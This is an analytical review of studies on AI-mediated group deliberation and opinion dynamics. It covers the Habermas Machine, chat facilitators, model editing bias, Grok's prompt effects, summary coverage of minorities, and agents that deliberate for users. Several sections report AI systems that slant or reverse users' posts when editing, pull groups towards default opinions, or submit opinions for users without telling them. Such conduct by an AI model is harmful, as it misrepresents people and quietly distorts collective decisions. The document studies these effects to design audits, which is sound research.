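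The study didn't measure reliance, so this is only one possible explanation. Minority members may have moved because they learned from the statement that they were outnumbered, or because the majority had supplied more of the arguments. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no clear link between the share of statements on the majority's side of the median opinion and movement towards the majority (P = 0.37). They conclude that the content of the statements caused the shift, not repeated exposure to the majority's position. Either way, an audit of the text alone would have found that the mediator favoured minorities and missed that beliefs moved towards the majority.

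### Shifts in the citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies, helped the researchers find 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes.

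Agreement within groups rose as before. Separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

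The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (P < 0.001 for both) and weaker for the other three, especially since the analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could easily have been due to chance.

The average rating on asylum rose, which averaging with equal influence can't explain, because it leaves a group's average opinion unchanged. Supporters must have had more influence, perhaps because they had better arguments or held their views more firmly, or because the mediator was biased toward their view.

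### What the test for AI bias can exclude

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether bias in the language model drove the assembly's shifts. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the members' median opinion, then checked whether more people moved towards agreement in groups where this share was higher. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, P = 0.152). They took this as evidence against the bias explanation.

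The result is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. If the slope is 0.11, replacing an even mix of statements with statements all on the "agree" side would be associated with about 5 or 6 more people in every 100 moving toward "agree". The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from just below zero to about 0.25. At the upper end, the increase would be about 12 in 100, as large as the whole shift on asylum.

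The test is also poorly suited to finding a lean that affects every group equally. If the mediator had pulled every statement about prisons equally far towards reducing the number of prisoners, comparing groups would reveal little, because they would all have seen similarly tilted statements. Comparing questions could help, but there were only nine, and people had their own reasons to change their views on each.

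The measure also doesn't capture how far a statement is from the median or what arguments it contains. A statement exactly at the median could present one side's reasons more persuasively. In the deliberative poll that Goyal and colleagues matched to transcripts, opinions moved more in groups that justified their statements better, so a bias in the choice of arguments might matter as much as a bias in position. Random error in placing texts on the line would make any real relationship look weaker.

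The test is therefore evidence against a strong lean that varied between groups, but a moderate or uniform lean could still have existed. A better experiment would randomly assign groups to mediators with different known leans and compare their members' later opinions. It would also include a comparison group, which the assembly lacked, of people who answered the same questions twice without a mediator.

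### Facilitators in live group chats

In the Habermas Machine's caucus, the mediator controls everything participants learn about one another. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied the more common situation in which people talk directly and an AI system joins in. In groups of three, 879 participants divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each covering a different three of the charities. Members chose their own split before and after each discussion, and groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

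The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models given the same brief instructions. The second, with 675 people, compared two kinds of facilitator, both based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no facilitator. One kind mainly summarised the discussion. The other intervened when it detected a problem from a list of common ones, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons.

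| | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before (0–100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after (0–100) | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly. But there was very little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator already finished at the maximum of 100. Everyone had the same information about the charities, few people had strong conflicts of interest, and the payment rule rewarded agreement. The result provides little evidence about groups that start far apart, like those discussing asylum or compulsory voting.

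The problem-spotting facilitator also had instructions that could slow agreement. It most often concluded that the group had agreed too early or without justification, and it usually responded by checking whether people really agreed.

### Different decisions with the same level of agreement

Parisi and colleagues compared the final allocations to see whether a facilitator influenced which split a group chose. A measure of agreement doesn't show this, because a group can agree completely on any split. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33.3% that each of the three charities would get in an equal split.

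Reading the transcripts suggested a cause. Facilitators often restated participants' proposed splits more formally, including the unusual ones. This could give an outlying proposal extra weight. For example, if three people propose giving a charity 30%, 30% and 60%, the average is 40%. If the facilitator's repetition makes the 60% proposal count twice, the average rises to 45%.

In one discussion from the first study, a participant proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to an orphans' charity. Another preferred giving 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans' charity, but offered to change. The facilitator restated both splits, and the first participant then offered to accept the 50/50 split. The facilitator proposed this more extreme split to the group, which settled on it. All three members already favoured the animal charities, so we can't tell from the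 transcript whether the group would have ended there anyway.

The steering analysis was exploratory. Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement, and testing nine charities with two facilitators required 18 comparisons. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had P values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. But the members of a group usually finish with nearly the same allocation, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence. Repeating outliers also doesn't explain why this charity lost money instead of gaining it, which would depend on whether the unusual proposals were mostly low or mostly high.

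Researchers could test whether the effect is real by naming the charity and the direction of the shift before running a replication. They could test the proposed cause by randomly varying whether the facilitator repeats participants' numbers.

### Feeling included

Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many described it as inclusive. When explaining why they preferred one of the facilitators, people mentioned inclusion 90 times for the summarising one and 106 times for the problem-spotting one. Inclusion was the second most common theme for each, after the structure that summaries provided for the first and the questions that prompted people to think for the second.

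However, participation was no more equal. The variance in how many messages the three members sent hardly changed, and participants sent slightly fewer messages overall. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote 128. In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as much as the people it was helping.

Parisi and colleagues call the result an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, because ratings of feeling heard didn't rise either, so the impression of greater inclusion comes only from people's written explanations. Someone can also feel included because a facilitator acknowledged their point, without sending more messages. But neither the messages nor the ratings show who influenced the decision. Comparing each member's first allocation with the group's final one would show this better.

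People who cared more about the outcome were also less likely to prefer having no facilitator and somewhat more likely to prefer the problem-spotting one. Parisi and colleagues connect this with 2024 research by Govers, Velloso and colleagues on AI mediation in online debates, citing it as evidence that a mediator's style affects how people perceive it and how much help they want.

### Conversations with an AI are not group mediation

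*DeliberationBench* was a much larger experiment on AI influence, in which 4,088 people in the United States each talked to one of six language models rather than in groups. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could check whether the conversations moved opinions in the same direction as the polls had.

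Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain more support in the conversations, on questions about both American politics and AI chatbots. The control group showed no such association, so thinking about the questions twice or merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions.

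Each person heard only from a language model that never received the other participants' opinions, so these systems were not mediators in the sense used here. In the models' terms, the AI could have a lean and people could rely on it, but there were no mediator weights. The experiment can therefore show whether a language model moves opinions in a particular direction, but not whether a mediator represents a group fairly or brings its members' opinions closer together.

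The deliberative polls and the AI conversations differed in how they affected the spread of opinions. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 and the partisan gap did not change detectably. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (P = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that the conversations polarised people, though it is better evidence that they lacked the polls' unifying effect.

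One possible reason, which the researchers suggest but did not test, is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Another is that each person had a different conversation, whereas everyone in a Habermas Machine group sees the same statement, which gives them a common point to move towards.

The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though users rated them differently. If they all lean the same way, replacing one with another as mediator would not remove the lean, and comparing their effects would not reveal it. Their agreement with the deliberative polls is somewhat reassuring, but only about the direction of their influence. As the researchers acknowledge, a language model might produce the same result through a different process.

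### Whether deliberation should aim at consensus

All these studies measure agreement, and the Habermas Machine selects statements that are likely to attract it. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, who is morally included in it and what kind of rationality it involves. According to Zaghouani, the central objection is that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another. On this reading, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the result that deliberation should be organised to reach.

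The objection applies even if the mediator weights everyone equally. A group could reach the average of its opinions because a well-written text made agreement easy, without anyone responding to anyone else's reasons. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly criticises the Habermas Machine for giving people a secondary role.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer the general objection, though they don't discuss Volpe's article. They argue that the goal is common ground, which people can accept without believing all of it. A statement of the group's disagreements also counts as common ground, and can serve as the agenda for the next meeting. They describe the system's statements as proposals that participants can criticise, change or reject, and say that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

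This is a good answer to the claim that the system must aim at unanimity, but a less convincing description of what the system rewards. A statement that records a disagreement wins only if it beats the alternatives in the simulated election and participants then prefer it too. If people like reading that they agree, statements that play down a conflict will tend to win. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recognise a related danger in large groups, where optimising for endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

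Zaghouani would require every statement to include a line naming the conflicts of values that remain, and would let participants challenge any clause they thought misrepresented them. Zaghouani hasn't tested this design. In Araújo's simulations, a moderate summary united two camps partly because it left out how far apart they were, so a more candid one might produce less agreement.

*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, tested two AI mediators on 16 students in the Netherlands, who discussed two climate policies in groups of four. In one session, the AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. In the other, it used a national survey of more than 12,000 people to identify a viewpoint missing from the group, and presented evidence for that viewpoint.

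Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when they used the system that looked for common ground. Most groups became more moderate with the system that added missing views. Xia and colleagues suggest that a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so a summary of its discussion has the same imbalance. This could also help explain why beliefs in the Habermas Machine study moved towards the majority.

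Four groups are far too few to establish either effect, and the researchers present their results as descriptive. The groups also started from different average positions in the two conditions, and none of them held a discussion without AI. Even if the effect is real, presenting missing views replaces one kind of mediator influence with another, because it deliberately pushes against the group and makes the outcome depend on which views the system identifies as missing.

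### Too few rounds to reach a fixed point

None of these experiments ran long enough to show what repeated mediation converges to. The Habermas Machine revised each group's statement only once. Parisi and colleagues' groups held three discussions, each about different charities, so no group returned to an earlier question. The conversations in *DeliberationBench* happened once. Xia and colleagues' AI systems intervened five times in a session, but the researchers recorded opinions only before the first intervention and after the last.

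Measuring a group's opinions only twice can't show whether they have settled or are still changing. Suppose a caucus closes 36% of the gap between its members in two rounds. If everyone has a reliance of 0.2 and no attachment to their starting opinion, the remaining gap is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original, and further rounds will shrink it toward zero as the group approaches consensus. If everyone instead has a stubbornness of 0.64 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the gap falls to the same 64% after one round and stays there permanently.

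These experiments haven't tested the models' most worrying predictions, that a lone holdout can win over a group and that a mediator's small bias can build up, because both concern long processes. To test them with real people, researchers would have to keep each group on the same question for many rounds, surveying its members after each one, until their answers stopped changing. To test the first prediction, they could give some groups a participant secretly instructed never to change position. To test the second, they could give other groups a mediator with a known bias.

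Longer processes with real consequences would also give people more reason to learn to manipulate the mediator. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine assumes participants state their views sincerely, and that some might discover how to influence its output after using it repeatedly. Someone who exaggerates an opinion in every round could appear never to change their mind, even if they had.

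The *Science* study had at most five participants in each mediated group. To handle 1,000 people, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statements at each level, but each level also adds a decision about whose views to pass on. If every level followed its majority, 9 people out of 25 could prevail. With five tables of five, they could win three tables by three votes to two, and those tables would outvote the other two. Assigning people to tables at random makes such an extreme result unlikely, but a fair result at every table still wouldn't guarantee a fair result overall.

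## Tests of the language models themselves

The *Science* study of the Habermas Machine could not rule out a bias that shifted every group's statement in the same direction. Researchers can test for such a bias more directly by giving a language model texts with known positions and measuring the positions of the texts it returns. These tests need few or no participants, so they are easy to repeat across many models and topics. They do require a way to score a text's position numerically, which is usually another AI model.

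### Editing a post without changing its meaning

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues first measured how nine language models change the opinions in texts they edit, then simulated social networks. Eight of the models were open-weight, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers asked the models either to improve a human-written Twitter post or to turn a one-sentence argument into a post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics.

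To score the texts, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each used a different embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each classifier compared a new text with the average "in favour" text and the average "against" text, and returned a score between 0 and 1. The final score was a weighted average of the five, with more weight given to the more accurate classifiers. This method put 90% of the human-written arguments and 87% of the human-written posts on the correct side.

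The bias is the edited text's score minus the original's, averaged over equal numbers of posts for and against. Many edits just make a post more emphatic, which raises the score of a supportive post and lowers the score of an opposing one. Averaging over a balanced set roughly cancels these effects, leaving any consistent shift in one direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics, including feminism, abortion and climate change, and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias.

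These averages leave out edits that moved a post to the other side of the question, because a user would probably not publish one. Such reversals were common for some models:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
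| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

(The gun control and death penalty figures come from the drafting task, and the rest from the improvement task.)

Some reversals are clear, as when Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with a hashtag calling abortion murder into one with #ProChoice. Others look like misreadings. One post expressed mock alarm about ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B treated the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with a call for climate action.

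Part of the measured bias could come from the scoring. The researchers checked their classifiers on human-written texts, but language models tend to write more warmly, and a classifier might mistake warmth for support. That might explain the exception for atheism, since a warmer post about religion would score as "against" atheism. Warmth can't explain all of the bias, because models also pushed texts about the death penalty towards "against". The biases also shifted in the expected directions when the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, so the scores respond to real changes in position.

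GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the opinions in far fewer posts than Gemma 3 12B on most topics, which suggests that more capable models may preserve opinions better. But larger models don't reliably do so. On feminism, Qwen3 32B reversed 36% of opposing posts, while the smaller Qwen3 8B reversed 30%.

A model's stated opinions predict only part of the bias it adds when editing. Tsirtsis and colleagues had five of the models write a statement on each topic, scored the statements, and compared the scores with each model's editing bias. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements, but their edits shifted posts against it. A mediator could therefore pass a test of its stated opinions and still bias the texts it writes.

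Nobody in this experiment decided whether to publish an edit. A user would probably notice a reversed opinion but might well accept a post slightly more supportive than the original, so the smaller shifts may matter more in practice. A mediated group has a better chance of catching a slant, because several people read the same statement and can object to it. But if the same model had already polished all the opinions they submitted, the mediator would start from slanted opinions.

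### One line in Grok's instructions

A lean can also come from the instructions a company gives its model. X's "Explain this post" feature uses xAI's model Grok to add context to other people's posts. X has published the instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run the same prompt with Grok 4.1 Fast.

The test used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, in three bullet points each time, which gave 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and 4% opposed it.

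The researchers define the support bias as the difference between two probabilities:

support bias = P(claim is pro-life, given a pro-life post) − P(claim is pro-choice, given a pro-choice post)

The estimate is 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones, a difference of 0.04.

This alone doesn't prove that Grok was biased, because the pro-life posts might, for instance, have contained more claims that a search could back up. The second part of the audit avoids this problem by keeping the posts the same and removing the four guidelines for a good answer from X's prompt one at a time. Only one guideline made a clear difference to the bias. It was the instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it raised the support bias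 by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion or call for a pro-life answer. Someone reviewing the instructions might not have predicted its effect, and someone testing Grok without the instructions would have missed it. Auditors therefore have to test an AI mediator with the full prompt it will use to process participants' opinions, and repeat the test whenever the operator changes that prompt.

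The posts were all from 2016 and covered one topic, so the audit can't show whether the guideline has the same effect on other subjects. The researchers also didn't measure whether the explanations changed any reader's mind.

### Whether summaries cover minority views

Unlike an editor, a mediator has to compress many people's texts, and earlier research on product reviews suggests that this can distort the balance of opinion. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei et al., 2024) compared how positive Amazon reviews were with how positive their summaries were. Human summarisers kept roughly the same balance as the reviews. Automatic summarisers exaggerated the majority's view and tended to leave out a minority of complaints, perhaps because they had learned from mostly positive reviews. One of the systems, CopyCat, dates from 2020, so these results are weak evidence about current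 language models.

Araújo cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a summary can be close in meaning to the original texts without covering the range of opinions in them. If 95 out of 100 comments make the same point, a summary of that point alone will closely match almost all of them, so checking that a summary resembles its sources can miss omitted opinions.

In a larger and more recent test, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten public questions (*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 2025). Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated an AI-written summary on how well it represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and useful for policy it was. The researchers trained a small language model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary,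 then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

To study minorities, they asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. They defined minority opinions in two ways. One was to ask people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other was to have software find texts that were unusual compared with others on the same side or theme. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored on representation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

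| How the researchers identified the minority | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People said their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the text unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random selection, for comparison | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

These gaps are small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores, so for some models, belonging to a self-described minority on tariffs mattered about as much as the choice of model. The two definitions also covered almost entirely different people. Many who felt isolated had written fairly typical opinions, often with a lot of uncertainty, and the unusual texts tended to come from people who didn't see themselves as a minority.

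The random comparison shows that the gaps don't arise just because one group is smaller. The summaries still may not be the cause, because the scoring model might give uncertain or unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. A stronger check would be to score minority opinions against summaries that people had confirmed included them.

A gap in coverage can also appear when a mediator gives everyone equal weight. Suppose 90 people support a tariff and 10 oppose it, and the summary devotes a tenth of its words to the opponents. The opponents will find less of their reasoning in the text than the supporters will, even though each person has the same weight. In the Habermas Machine's first statements, the minority's weight matched its share of the group, but minority members could still have felt poorly represented. Whether a mediator should give a minority more than proportional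 weight depends on the purpose of the summary. A list of arguments that a policymaker must answer, for example, needs to include an important objection even if only one person raised it.

The summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. This is a reason to doubt that a mediator can simply read thousands of contributions at once. Enríquez and colleagues also cite this paper as evidence that the order of contributions affects the summary, but its current version reports no meaningful effect.

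Views can also disappear before a model starts writing, because an AI search system first chooses which sources to read. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines which Reddit communities the system retrieves, which posts and comments it selects, and how it rewrites them. A mediator that read only some of the contributions to a large consultation would need the same kind of audit, since even perfectly balanced writing can't restore a view that was left out during selection.

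Asking a model to work in stages, for example by first counting how often each view appears, can help it cover minority opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this works better with larger models, because smaller ones may fail at the counting step.

Another proposal is to compare the summaries of several models. *When Models Disagree* (2026) develops this idea using 1,260 public comments to the US Department of Agriculture on what shops must stock to take part in a food assistance programme. Where the models interpret the comments differently, a person can read the originals. This could catch errors specific to one model, but it would miss any that the models share. The editing tests found similar biases in models from different companies.

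### Groups of models agree at the expected speed but in the wrong place

Groups made up only of language models can talk for far longer than people would tolerate, so researchers can use them to study what repeated discussion converges to. Yazici and colleagues ran networks of 20 agents, all based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds. Each agent started for, against or neutral on a topic such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work. In every round it read its neighbours' latest messages and its own, then wrote a new one. The researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" ones 60%, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. They therefore knew the intended weights, whereas nobody knows the weights people use in a human group.

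OpenAI's GPT-5 nano scored each message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In 315 experiments, the standard deviation of opinions within a group fell to an average of 0.083. When the prompts described agents as self-confident or open-minded without giving numbers, the standard deviation ended about twice as high, at 0.165.

Disagreement faded at about the speed DeGroot's model predicts, but the model predicted the agents' final opinions poorly. Its typical error was 0.32, nearly a third of the scale. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

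The topic mattered much more than the starting opinions. In another 150 experiments, the researchers gave most agents the same starting position. Groups discussing bitcoin tended to move against it even when most agents had started in favour, and groups discussing veganism tended to move in favour of it.

It may seem odd that a model could get the speed right and the destination so wrong, but a slight pull towards a default opinion is enough to cause this. Suppose that after averaging what they hear, all the agents move 5% of the way towards the same default, d:

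x(t+1) = 0.95·Tx(t) + 0.05·d

The pull is the same for everyone, so it doesn't keep agents apart. It only multiplies the second eigenvalue by 0.95. If that eigenvalue is 0.8, disagreement halves every 2.5 rounds instead of every 3.1, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. But the pull also closes 5% of the distance between the group and d in every round:

| Rounds | Where DeGroot's model puts the group | Where the group is with the pull |
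|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

(Here d is 0.2, and the centrality-weighted average of the starting opinions is 0.8.)

After 80 rounds, the starting opinions account for less than 2% of the result. The same equation describes a mediator with a fidelity of 0.95 and a group with no stubbornness, except that here the participants themselves have the lean.

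Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested whether a pull towards a fixed opinion explains discussions between language models. They simulated discussions with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and fitted equations with different combinations of peer influence, stubbornness, homophily and this pull. Adding the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The fixed opinion depended on both the model and the topic, so a designer would have to measure it for each pairing of model and topic.

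Yazici and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was cheap and fast, and stronger models have since replaced it. They saw similar biases in other models but give no figures. None of the studies here tested the most capable models available in late 2026.

### Why other studies report a good fit

Other researchers have found that the classical models describe discussions between language models well. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He et al., 2026) reports that groups of identical language models followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly. When the prompts let agents take their initial beliefs into account, most groups also fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with Mistral Large the main exception.

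These results needn't contradict those of Yazici and colleagues. Their study measured how closely the agents' opinions followed the update rule, and a rule can be nearly right for each update but wrong about where the opinions end up. In the example above, the pull moves the group by at most 0.03 in any one round.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German centre for information security, studied much shorter discussions in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*. They had five agents answer multiple-choice questions over five rounds, with every agent reading the others' answers. They used GPT-5.4 Mini and two versions of Qwen2.5, and gave some agents roles such as doctor or careless student. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted the agents' changing beliefs closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.002, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points in the probability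 of an answer.

But Bause and colleagues estimated new weights for every question. With five agents, that means 25 adjustable numbers per question, so the fit describes a discussion that has already happened. Yazici and colleagues set the weights in advance and tried to predict the result, which is a much harder test.

The changing weights are the most useful finding for mediation. Bause and colleagues compare the group to a mixture of experts, a system that sends each question to the component best suited to answer it. Agents that were stubborn or more confident than the others tended to gain influence. A statistical model using measures such as confidence and agreement with the group could identify the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Giving confident agents more influence helps when their confidence reflects knowledge, but it spreads their mistakes when they are wrong. The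 groups often did better than a simple average of their members' first answers.

The groups also reached consensus more consistently than the researchers expected. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, even slight stubbornness normally preserves some disagreement. Language models may yield more readily than people do, which would make them poor stand-ins for people in tests of whether a mediator can unite a divided group.

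A stricter test is whether opinions ever leave the range they started in, which neither DeGroot's model nor Friedkin and Johnsen's allows. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. In some discussions, the agents' confidence in the right answer rose above the highest level any of them had started with.

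To explain this, they gave each agent a hidden "anchor", an opinion that keeps pulling it whatever the others write. They fitted the equations to some discussions and used them to predict others. The table shows how much of the variation in round-to-round changes each equation predicted, where 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than always predicting the average change:

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | With hidden anchors |
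|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Anchors clearly improve the predictions for Llama and make them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss-20b follows ordinary averaging, but that equation predicts only 13% of the variation, so it does not describe the model well either. Because the tests covered only 30 short discussions per model, all on medical questions, the results mainly show that one language model's behaviour does not reliably predict another's.

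Models can also distort opinions in different ways as they pass them on. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the stance that goes into a model with the stance that comes out. Two versions of GPT-5.4 exaggerated opinions equally on both sides, Llama 4 Scout shifted all opinions downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated negative opinions. In groups that followed DeGroot's rule, one-sided distortions built up until the agents agreed confidently on the wrong value. Agents that stayed attached to their starting opinions ended much closer to the correct one. This matches the prediction that stubbornness limits how far a small bias can grow, although these agents were programmed to be stubborn and people may behave differently.

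### When AI representatives deliberate for people

*Habermolt* combines the roles of participant and mediator. An AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a written profile, and joins deliberations on the user's behalf. The agent can write an opinion from the profile alone, without telling the user at the time.

If these agents have default opinions, those defaults may distort the group's views before aggregation begins. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara hold opinions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and each one's agent shifts that opinion 30% of the way towards a default of 0.9. The agents submit 0.83, 0.55 and 0.27. A mediator that weighted them equally would report 0.55, although the three people's average opinion is 0.4, and nothing in the vote or the summary would reveal the error.

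The evidence that this happens on the platform is suggestive. Opinions that agents wrote from profiles alone were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. Agents that users hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar to one another, so the cause is probably not specific to one model. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. But the researchers measured the similarity of the texts, and two people can use the same phrases to argue for different positions. They also didn't ask users how well each opinion matched their own, which would be the most direct test.

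Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, but the researchers treat the low number as a problem and suggest making corrections easier. By contrast, participants in the Habermas Machine have to read and criticise a draft before the process continues.

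Even when a user corrects the profile, opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere do not change, so a very active agent could leave the same mistake in dozens of deliberations.

### Errors in the scores

Habermolt's researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The judges used the agents' profiles and opinions to decide whether each statement represented them better than a basic summary written by a single model. The platform's own voting system did best with both judges, winning 62% of GPT-5.4 Mini's clear decisions and 93% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

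The judges disagreed sharply about another method, in which a single model wrote the statement with instructions to be specific. Its statements won 26% of the comparisons when GPT-5.4 Mini judged them and 87% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A researcher who used only one judge could have concluded that specific statements represent people well or that they represent them poorly, depending on which judge it was.

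Language models' ratings of summaries also agree only partly with people's. Zhu and colleagues found that the correlation never exceeded 0.4 for general-purpose models. Their specially trained scorer did better, at about 0.48, but that still leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

Random scoring errors largely cancel when researchers average thousands of scores, so even a weak scorer can detect a real difference between two large groups of texts. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, and these can look exactly like a lean in the model under test.

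Comparing scores before and after a discussion removes some of these errors. If GPT-5 nano rated every message about bitcoin too negatively by the same amount, the error would affect the agents' first and last messages equally, so it couldn't explain why groups moved against bitcoin. But the comparison fails if the style of the messages changes. Agents might start with blunt slogans and end with long, qualified paragraphs, and the model might score the qualifications as opposition. Having people rate a random sample of early and late messages, without knowing which were which, would show whether the opinions had changed.
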